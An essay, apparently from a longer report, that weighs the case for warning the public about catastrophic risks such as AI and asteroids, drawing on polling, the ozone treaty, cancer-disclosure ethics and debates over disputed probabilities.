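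He also faces state charges of attempted murder and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers told Bloomberg Government that this was "a property crime at best" (*Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). His attorney said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco (*Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

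If the allegations are true, fear of extinction shaped his choice of target, but he might have been violent without it. A person with psychosis may build a delusion out of whatever is in the news. He can't have been reacting to the warnings of Coxon and Hubinger, which came five months later.

Experiments will never measure the risk that a warning moves a listener to violence. If one listener in 50 million turned violent, a warning that reached 100 million people would produce two attackers, while a trial with 10,000 participants would almost certainly find none. The harm is real, but it has to be weighed against whatever the warning achieves among everyone else.

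Fear of extinction is only one of several motives for threatening the AI industry. Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reports that threats against AI companies were rising by July. But The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, found that most of the violent rhetoric it surveyed threatened data centres, and that activists often directed vitriol at the local officials who decide whether to allow them. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that AI enthusiasts may add to the problem, because people can become desperate when they hear that AI will disrupt their lives whatever they do. If so, a warning that offers peaceful ways to reduce the danger should be less likely to lead to violence than one that calls the danger unstoppable.

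### Emergency powers

Governments can do far more damage than a lone attacker, and they too may reason that almost anything is justified when the stakes are high enough. In late 2001, according to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. The following year President George W. Bush argued that the country could not wait for final proof of Iraq's weapons, since the proof might come as a mushroom cloud. American forces invaded Iraq in 2003, and inspectors found that it had no active nuclear weapons programme.

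Cheney's rule contradicts the argument from expected harm, though the two may sound alike. Treating a 1% chance as a certainty overstates the expected harm a hundredfold. The rule also leaves out the harm done by the response, which is close to certain in a war. Someone who calculated the expected harm properly would have to count any deaths a precaution would cause, but might still support an expensive one.

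No government has yet claimed emergency powers on the ground that AI might cause extinction. The public might tolerate it, since people in Billet's survey who thought the end was near were more willing to support a list of extreme measures that included martial law. So far American officials seem more worried about public alarm about AI than about extinction. The Debrief describes their concern about "anti-tech" extremism and quotes a prediction that disruption from AI could lead to large protests, then to civil unrest and violence. Officials who expect this may start to treat peaceful campaigners as a threat, much as the authorities in New Orleans put stopping looters ahead of rescuing people.

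## Should warnings go to everyone or only to those in charge?

A warning that only ministers and specialists hear can't start a bank run or keep teenagers awake. The physicist Leo Szilard warned privately in 1939, when he feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, and Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium within days of receiving it. This eventually led to an American bomb. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it on Japan before publicly offering terms of surrender. The petition failed, and because the project was secret, the signatories couldn't take their argument to the voters.

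People who worry about AI have argued for years about whether to follow Szilard's example. Most agree that officials should hear about the danger, but they disagree about whether telling everyone else would help.

### The case for speaking quietly

*Should AI safety be a mass movement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, leans towards speaking to officials and experts. They can act directly, and persuading a few of them is quicker than persuading millions of voters, which matters if dangerous AI is close. A small audience will also listen to a complicated argument, which a mass campaign tends to reduce to slogans. If voters split into "pro-safety" and "anti-safety" camps, each attached to a party, it becomes harder to work with the anti-safety party.

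The post points out that officials already deal with some dangers that most voters never think about, such as biological weapons and asteroid impacts. But looking for asteroids costs a government very little and no company profits from asteroid impacts, whereas slowing down AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal. Officials seldom impose costs like that unless they expect voters to punish them for doing nothing.

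The post's other examples are American policies on AI that owed little to public opinion. One is the executive order President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Revoking it probably did him little political harm, since no large group of voters had asked for it.

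Those in charge may also have reasons to ignore what they hear. The warning about *Challenger*'s seals reached only managers who wanted to launch. With AI, many of the best-informed insiders own shares in the companies that would have to slow down. A Quinnipiac University poll found in September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That doesn't prove they are untrustworthy, but few people would choose to leave the matter to them.

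### Attention hazards

Secrecy may also avoid what *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) calls an "attention hazard", a risk that someone creates merely by drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has countless options and has to work out which are worth trying. If a government talks constantly about defending itself against engineered viruses, it tells its enemies that viruses are a promising weapon.

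Public warnings seem to have drawn terrorists' attention to a weapon at least once. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the head of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

Keeping quiet can attract attention too. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A more serious case came in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb.

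Warnings about AI seem to have attracted people to the technology, but mainly people with money and expertise. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what Google might do with advanced AI. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn that AI could cause extinction, had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and had been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran.

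For AI, attention hazards were never a good reason to prefer a select audience. A billionaire who hears that AI may become dangerously powerful can build it, unlike an ordinary voter. This argument has lost most of its remaining force now that more than a billion people use AI and nobody needs a warning to learn that it is powerful. It still applies to details, such as exactly how an AI agent could evade its monitors.

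### What people in AI safety said before 2023

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the field deliberately excluded the public, and that for years researchers, executives and policymakers talked in private. Some people objected early on, including Freitas-Groff (2017), who doubted in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* that winning public support would be counterproductive. He thought that confrontational campaigns might polarise people but careful, friendly ones need not, and that the benefits could outweigh some polarisation and some bad explanations.

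The blogger Scott Alexander gave reasons for caution about slowing AI in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (August 2022). He compared the field to a world in which oil companies and environmentalists were friends. He argued that a fight with the AI companies might end the cooperation that let safety researchers work inside them, and that slowing the more careful companies might let less careful ones take the lead. Four months later the researcher Katja Grace replied to arguments of this kind in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She suspected that the people hardest to convince were intellectuals close to the debate, and that most others would readily accept that superintelligent machines sound dangerous.

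One researcher recalls, in a comment under *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment*, that he did much less technical work and more outreach in 2022, partly because he had met well-connected people at a rich person's party who were growing anxious about AI. Some of his projects were for experts and some for the general public.

Grace has mostly been right that the public can grasp the danger. Large majorities now tell pollsters they are concerned. But Jain found that few voters treat AI as a leading issue, so Grace was more right about public belief than about political pressure.

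Alexander's fear of a fight has partly come true. When insiders warned the public in September 2026, the heads of several AI companies responded by calling for a slowdown, so the warning did not end cooperation. But parts of the industry had already funded a campaign group, Leading the Future, to oppose candidates who wanted stricter rules. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes how the group targeted Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who was behind an AI safety bill. The attack, part of a $100 million effort, boosted his campaign. He is only one candidate, but a politician who can tell voters who is attacking him is a greater threat to a lobby than a quiet conversation with an official.

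### Have warnings divided the parties?

Americans who worry about AI often point to climate change, on which Democrats and Republicans have moved far apart. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* urges people not to let AI divide the parties in the same way, though it admits that the reasons for the climate split are unclear.

A gap has now opened. The first row of the table comes from YouGov, the second from Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and the last two from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). "Left" means liberals in the first row and Democrats in the others.

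| Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023: left 42%, right 45% | 2026: left 61%, right 44% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023: left 46%, right 59% | 2025: left 51%, right 50% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 2024: left 59%, right 60% | 2026: left 65%, right 53% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024: left 54%, right 70% | 2026: left 74%, right 61% |

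On extinction, conservatives went from three points ahead of liberals to 17 points behind. The gap between the parties is probably narrower, since both contain moderates. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, although the question was not specifically about AI.

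Conservatives' concern hardly changed, so the warnings don't seem to have provoked a backlash on the right, but they could have opened a gap by persuading only liberals. There is a little evidence for that. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to different messages about AI. One message, tested in July 2026, was that people should worry because Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

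In August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and the new script worked with both liberals and conservatives. The groups were small, and the script had changed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that conservatives had doubted the speakers more than the danger.

The timing points to another cause. The warnings were already in the news in April 2023, when liberals and conservatives still agreed. More than 1,000 technology leaders had recently called for a pause in AI development, and YouGov was asking about extinction. As late as October 2025, Travis M. of the research group Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. But Democrats and Republicans have swapped places on whether to trust the government with AI since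 Trump took office in January 2025 and allied himself with the AI industry.

That swap alone would be weak evidence, because people tend to trust a government run by their own party. But a partisan gap has also appeared on questions that have little to do with extinction. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found no detectable difference between the parties through 2025 in how likely workers thought AI was to displace them, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points in early 2026. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. Anthropic's gap was only one point, although its leaders warn about AI at least as loudly as OpenAI's and it had quarrelled openly with the Trump administration over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If warnings alone made people take sides, Anthropic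 should be one of the most divisive companies on the list.

Liberals' heavier use of AI could also contribute to their greater worry, but only slightly. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. But Bloom and Makridis put frequent use at work at 30% for Democrats and 25% for Republicans. If those five extra people in every hundred were each 26 points more likely to be concerned, they would add only about 1.3 points to the gap.

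The change of president, and Trump's support for the industry, probably did more than the warnings to divide the parties, though nobody has tested this directly. If so, the gap between the parties should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president who is friendly to AI companies. It would also mean that warning only officials would not have kept the issue out of party politics, because a president can take a side on AI whether or not anyone has warned the public.

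Democrats and Republicans have so far been more divided on beliefs than on policy. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little about AI. But if Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, and therefore many Republican votes, so even a moderate split could stop it.

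### Campaigning on nearer harms

Some campaigners propose telling everyone about AI but focusing mainly on concerns other than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argued for this in November 2025, using a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. When asked, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, but people ranked AI itself well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. The paper's advice is to start from what people already care about and use their support to win rules that also guard against catastrophe.

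Some teenagers have killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the press reported these deaths in August 2025. A law passed in response could require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also be useful against a rogue AI. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to the way separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

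Nearer harms can also unite people from opposing parties. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes progressives and Trump supporters turning out against the same data centres.

There is less evidence that this strategy leads people to act than that it makes them concerned. In the paper's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The paper also recommends mental health as a theme, but even leaving out the unpopular message about an AI therapist, people picked the other two mental health messages as least compelling about as often as most compelling.

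The main objection is that people who join a campaign about jobs or children will want remedies for those problems, and those remedies may do nothing to prevent extinction. An age limit on chatbots won't stop an AI agent from escaping, and a company that can't build a data centre in one town may build it in another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, ranging from simple disclosure rules to safety tests and bans on new data centres. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could stall at shallow measures that calm the public without reducing the larger danger.

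How serious this objection is depends on how much easier the nearer campaign is to win. Suppose a campaign about extinction has a 5% chance of securing a law that would remove a fifth of the risk, while a campaign about children has a 50% chance of securing one that would remove a hundredth. The expected reductions are:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010

0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005

The campaign about extinction will almost certainly fail, but on average it reduces the risk of extinction twice as much as the other campaign does. The other campaign would reduce it just as much if its law removed a fiftieth of the risk, and it would also protect some children.

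Campaigners could avoid much of the problem by choosing policies before deciding how to argue for them. In the July focus groups, Engagious found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. The August script began with jobs, children and data centres, then covered the Hugging Face attack before raising catastrophe and the six policies. But a supporter who joined to save their job may lose interest when they realise a kill switch won't save it, and focus groups are too short to show whether that happens.

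### The ozone treaty

The campaign to save the ozone layer combined public alarm with expert negotiation, and it succeeded. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases found in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The press explained that this could cause more skin cancer. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and the government banned most of them in 1978.

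In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase them out completely. Every country in the United Nations has joined the treaty. In an assessment published in early 2023, scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

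Public alarm did not make ozone a party issue. Ronald Reagan, who disliked regulation, backed the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to none. This counts against the idea that warning everyone must divide them.

But ozone had advantages that AI lacks. Anyone could switch deodorants at little cost and know that this reduced the harm slightly. Scientists could measure the ozone layer as it thinned. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, earned only a small part of its income from them and expected to sell substitutes. In 2007, Sunstein compared the ozone treaty with the later Kyoto agreement on climate change and argued that the United States supported the ozone treaty largely because the expected benefits to Americans far exceeded the costs. If so, public pressure may have mattered less than the low cost of the remedy.

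The ozone case is still a useful example of how the public and specialists can divide the work. Consumers could force spray cans off the shelves, but specialists had to work out a timetable for each chemical and rules for trade with countries that refused to sign. Negotiators on AI would first have to agree on what to limit, such as computing power, particular abilities or the use of AI to build better AI. Most leading AI companies, unlike DuPont, would also be limiting their main business.

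## Do people have a right to be told?

The arguments so far have mostly been about what good or harm telling the public might do. But a doctor today would normally tell a patient that her cancer is incurable, even though the news can't save her, because it is her life. If the public has a similar right to be told about dangers to civilisation, it would hold even if nobody did anything useful with the news.

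### Risks that other people impose

One basis for a right to be told is consent. If your choices put me in danger, I should have a say in them, and I can't have one if I don't know about the danger. Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people have a right not to be put at risk by others' actions, though good enough reasons can override it.

Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or the manager can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected toll is 0.9 deaths if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair and infringe his rights.

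Now suppose the repairman hears the odds and volunteers. Much of the objection disappears, although he is just as likely to die. If the manager sends him in without mentioning the danger, that seems even worse than openly ordering him in, because he has no chance to refuse. So it matters morally whether he knows about the danger.

The manager can't get consent from all 10,000 neighbours, and Hansson doesn't think society could work if everyone had a veto over every risk. You could stop me driving through your town, and I could stop you heating your house with coal. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". He proposes instead that nobody should face a risk unless it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Other drivers endanger me, but I am allowed to drive too, and we all gain from the arrangement.

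Hansson's rule includes no explicit duty to tell people, and a government could in principle run a fair system in secret, but nobody outside the government could check that it was fair. A right to be told is also much easier to defend than a right to refuse, because it doesn't give everyone a veto. If everyone could forbid driving, nobody would drive, whereas people still drive when everyone knows that cars kill.

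The argument also applies to people in other countries. An American can at least argue that her country's nuclear weapons protect her from attack. If a nuclear winter would starve people in Kenya, they share the risk but get little of the protection, so under Hansson's rule they have a stronger complaint than she does. They can't vote in American elections, so being told about the risk may be the only part of their claim that anyone can easily meet.

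People still have a claim to be told when experts disagree. Hansson points out that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Someone who hears only from the reassuring experts doesn't know how large that part is.

### Risks that nobody imposes

The danger from an asteroid seldom stays purely natural once somebody knows about it, so the argument from consent may give people a right to hear about it even though nobody chose to send it towards the Earth. A government that decides not to pay for a deflection mission has chosen to leave people at risk. Even an attempt at deflection can impose a risk, because a push that is too weak may move the point of impact from one country to another.

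The argument fails completely only if the impact is certain and nobody can do anything about it. In that case no one chooses the danger, and officials can choose only whether to keep it secret. Natural risks are also a small part of the problem. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) puts the best guess for human extinction from natural hazards at no more than 0.05% a century. It cites several scholars who put the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes, a broader category than extinction, at one in six or higher.

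### Who should decide for humanity?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp are mainly concerned with the people who study these dangers and advise governments about them. They describe a field clustered around Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area that gets a disproportionate share of its money from very rich donors. Its most influential definition of an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree, and they object to a small group with unusual values deciding which risks humanity should take.

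They want citizens' assemblies to debate proposed policies, and the wider public to approve them. An assembly can't calculate an asteroid's orbit, but its members can judge whether the benefits of a technology are worth a given risk, as long as someone has told them about the risk.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that large and varied groups make better decisions than a few experts. A related result, the Condorcet jury theorem, shows that this depends on how likely each person is to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the theorem as the basis of a central defence of democracy. Suppose that 1,001 people vote independently on a question with one right answer. If each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. At 45%, the majority will be right only about 0.1% of the time, far less often than a single voter picked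 at random. Anyone who wants the public to decide therefore has a strong reason to inform it first.

People who give warnings may not like what an informed public decides. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Voters could equally decide that AI is worth a 1% chance of catastrophe. Under the democratic argument, they have a claim to the information however they would use it.

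Governments have often responded to a danger by telling people less. According to Cremer and Kemp, the threat of nuclear war led the United States to adopt unprecedented military secrecy and to let the president alone order a launch. They doubt that the secrecy did much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Time to change plans

Even if the public has nothing left to decide together, individuals still have their own decisions to make. Someone who may not have long to live might want to make peace with a brother, leave a job or spend more time with her children. If officials don't tell her about the danger, she may put these things off until it is too late.

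The larger the risk, the stronger this claim is. A 40-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 2% or 3% chance of dying within ten years from ordinary causes. A further 10% chance of dying in a catastrophe would make her about five times as likely to die before doing something she had put off for a decade. A further 0.1% would make almost no difference. An 80-year-old already has about an even chance of dying within ten years, so even the further 10% would make much less difference to him.

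Small risks matter more for longer plans. A couple deciding whether to have a child may care about the next 70 years, over which a steady risk of 0.1% a year adds up to nearly 7%. Many couples would have the child anyway, but others might not, and an official has no obvious right to make that choice for them by keeping quiet.

### Distress and the right not to know

The main argument for silence is that frightening news only makes people unhappy if they can't use it. The distress may fade, as it mostly did after the false missile alert in Hawaii, but people there soon learned that no missile was coming.

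Some people would also choose not to hear. A child of someone with Huntington's disease, a fatal and incurable brain disorder, has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show who has inherited the disease, but most people at risk decide not to take it. A 1997 Council of Europe convention recognises people's right to know what others have found out about their health, and their right to refuse that information.

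The right to refuse information is hard to extend to a public danger. If one reluctant listener could stop everyone else from hearing, that person would have the kind of veto that Hansson rejects. A more modest version would require only that nobody force the news on people who don't want it. NASA came close to this with the asteroid 2024 YR4 by putting the odds on a web page that people could choose to visit. But newspapers then reported the odds, so anyone who wanted to avoid them would have had to avoid the news altogether.

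### The secret asteroid

In February 2003 Geoffrey Sommer of the Rand Corporation, a research organisation that advises the American government, defended secrecy at a scientific meeting in Denver. *Preparing for The Big One* (Amos, 2003) quotes him as saying, "If an extinction-type impact is inevitable, then ignorance for the populace is bliss." He meant an asteroid that nobody could intercept or escape. He argued that a warning would then save no lives and would only cause panic and overreaction.

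The remark angered so many people that Sommer stopped giving interviews, as Dye (2003) reported in *The Time Is Now*. An opinion piece published with SpaceDaily's *The Human Dimensions Of A Near-Earth Object Impact* (2003) complained that he had delighted conspiracy theorists, who had always said that astronomers would cover up an impact.

Lee Clarke, the sociologist who later co-wrote *Elites and Panic*, spoke at the same meeting. He told the BBC that he would want to know, and that "it's not up to some bureaucrat to keep that from me". He also argued that officials who withhold information for fear of hysteria may lose the public's trust.

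Sommer went further in The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'*, saying that when a problem is highly uncertain, "there is an opportunity to spin the problem to avoid global panic". Spinning an uncertain risk is much harder to defend than keeping a certain impact secret, because the officials may be wrong and other people may be able to correct them. In March 1998 astronomers announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and might even hit it. The announcement caused a scare, but it also prompted a search for earlier images of the asteroid. Within about a day, others had found it in photographs from 1990, which ended the scare by showing that it would miss by a wide margin.

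Secrecy would probably fail anyway. *Whom should we call?*, a paper on how astronomers should announce impacts, concludes that "secrecy is impossible" because astronomers need help from colleagues all over the world. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that at least 63 observatories and other instruments contributed more than 500 observations of that asteroid. In 1998, The Christian Science Monitor's *Who Plays Paul Revere When a Comet Is Coming?* reported that even some amateurs could already calculate an orbit.

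Astronomers do withhold some information for a while. Borzych describes how three teams in the United States and Europe checked one another's first estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, about 0.05%, before posting it. A NASA official later asked other organisations to keep their messages consistent with NASA's. He told them it was too early to publish maps of where the asteroid might hit, because the maps would contain large errors and the odds would probably soon fall. A delay to check the facts is easier to justify than Sommer's silence, because officials still mean to tell people the truth.

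Still, suppose the impact is certain and six months away, and the few people who know can keep it secret. The best argument for silence is then that people might stop going to work, even if they didn't panic. Farmers would have little reason to plant crops, and many nurses would want to be with their families, so a lot of people could spend their last months hungry and in pain. Clarke's research on disasters can't rule this out, because people in an earthquake or a flood usually expect to need their jobs and neighbours afterwards.

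Sommer counts survival as the only benefit of a warning, but many people would greatly value six months to say goodbye or pray. The officials who kept the secret would have that time themselves, while everyone else went on working and saving for nothing. If a reporter asked whether an asteroid was coming, the officials would also have to lie.

These are reasons enough to tell people, unless officials have good evidence that food and medical care would collapse.

 

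Sommer's argument does not extend to nuclear war or AI, because people can still reduce those dangers. In his dissertation, Sommer (2004) concluded that people who warn of a hazard should not stand to benefit from the warning. The same principle should apply to people who keep quiet about a danger they profit from.

### What doctors told cancer patients

Doctors once kept bad news from patients for much the same reasons Sommer gave. Donald Oken's survey of doctors at a Chicago hospital, published in 1961, found that about 90% preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Novack and colleagues put the same questions to the staff of a university hospital, and 97% of those who replied preferred to tell patients (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979).

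Only 264 of the 699 doctors replied, and those who favoured openness may have been more likely to reply. Even if every doctor who didn't reply opposed telling patients, about 37% of all the staff would still have favoured it. The change was also far from universal. In one 1993 survey, nearly 60% of European gastroenterologists did not routinely tell patients who didn't ask.

American doctors became more open for several reasons. CancerNetwork explains that they had once equated a patient's benefit with medical benefit, but later saw that they had to consider the patient's own beliefs and goals. Treatment had also improved, so doctors had more to offer along with the diagnosis. This gives Sommer some support, since it suggests that doctors became more open partly because the news was more useful. But American doctors now normally tell patients their diagnosis even when the cancer is incurable.

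Doctors in both surveys mainly cited clinical experience as the basis for their policy, although the policies were opposite. Doctors who hardly ever told patients can't have had much experience of what happens when patients are told. Officials who are sure that the public couldn't cope with bad news may be in the same position.

The evidence on patients is mostly reassuring. Cancer specialists from many countries reported in the 1980s that patients who knew their diagnosis were more distressed for a while but coped better, and 68% thought the overall effect was good, though this was only their impression. Alexi Wright and colleagues (2008) followed 332 Americans with advanced cancer until they died. The 37% who had discussed the end of life with a doctor were not significantly more depressed or worried than the others. In their last week, 1.6% of those who had had the discussion were on a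 ventilator, compared with 11% of the rest. Doctors may have had these conversations with calmer patients, so the study can't prove that talking did no harm, but it suggests that people use such news to change how they spend the time they have left.

Courts have applied the duty to small risks as well. Nadine Montgomery, a diabetic woman in Scotland, had a 9% to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The baby would suffer the most serious harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases, so the overall chance of that was below 1 in 10,000. Her doctor didn't mention the problem, partly because she thought women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the doctor should have told her. The court said the test is whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would think the risk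 significant, and that percentages alone can't settle this.

### Asking a patient and asking a public

A doctor can find out how much a patient wants to know before telling her anything. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* found that only 28% of Korean Americans and 41% of Mexican Americans surveyed thought that patients should make their own decisions about life support, compared with 60% or more of African Americans and European Americans. Many of those who disagreed wanted the family to decide. The paper therefore recommends that doctors ask patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions themselves.

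An official can't ask the public whether it wants to hear about an asteroid without giving the news away. Her decision also applies to everyone, including those who would have chosen differently. And one citizen can't opt out of a nuclear war the way a patient can refuse treatment. *Informed Consent Out of Context* (Hansson, 2006) argues for similar reasons that medical consent is a poor model for decisions about groups.

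A society could, however, settle its policy in advance. Before anyone has found a dangerous asteroid, voters could decide whether they would want to hear about one that nobody could stop. The majority's choice would still bind the minority, but the same is true of most laws.

A policy of silence would do harm even if no such asteroid ever came. Officials would say there was nothing to worry about whether or not it was true, so people would have no reason to believe them. When NASA announced that the risk from 2024 YR4 had almost vanished, people had good reason to believe it, because NASA had also told them when the risk was rising.

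## How should a speaker present a probability that experts dispute?

Telling the truth about an asteroid is fairly easy, because astronomers mostly agree on the odds. When experts disagree, a speaker may lose the audience by mentioning every doubt or mislead it by leaving the doubts out. The climatologist Stephen Schneider, who helped show in 1986 that nuclear winter might be milder than Sagan's team thought, called this a "double ethical bind".

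In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told the magazine *Discover* that he and his colleagues, as scientists, promised to tell the whole truth, including all the caveats. As human beings they also wanted to prevent dangerous climate change, which required public support, and so a lot of media coverage. To get it, he said, they had to offer "scary scenarios" and simple, dramatic statements, and say little about their doubts. He thought no formula could solve this and each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both."

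Critics usually left out that last sentence. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in *APS News*, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, and quoted Schneider as saying, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had not said this, and Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print. In his reply, Schneider printed the whole passage and complained that even Simon's corrected version took his words out of context.

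Read in full, the passage is a complaint about short interviews rather than advice to exaggerate. But the critics had a point, since talk of a "balance" suggests that a scientist may give up some honesty to be more effective. Schneider gave stricter practical advice in his reply. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by longer articles and books that give the caveats. Scientists who give a probability should say whether it is objective or subjective and what it rests on. They should also make clear that science can address what might happen and how likely it is, but what to do about it is a question of values.

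Hubinger's post about AI meets part of this standard. He marks his figure of more than 10% as subjective with the words "I personally think", but he gives no basis for it in that sentence.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even an objective probability can mislead, because the argument behind it may contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give a formula for taking this into account. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Then:

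P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report can give only P(X|A). Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The reader should therefore put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the second half of the formula, so refining the original calculation would hardly change the estimate.

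A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw does not seem too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

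The formula matters most for claims of extreme safety, such as those about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed:

1. Any tiny black hole should evaporate almost at once.
2. Cosmic rays, which have been striking the Earth for billions of years, would also make such black holes. For these to be harmless and the collider's dangerous, black holes would have to lose their electric charge quickly without evaporating, which is unlikely on current physics.
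3. If stable, uncharged black holes could consume the Earth quickly, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability in their paper. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1) in a talk at Oxford. Even if the argument had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one in a million chance of disaster, the risk would be one in a trillion, more than 10²⁸ times Mangano's figure.

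Ord and colleagues approved of the layered arguments, because three independent arguments are much less likely to all fail than a single one is, but they still wanted more work done. They gave an example in which society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

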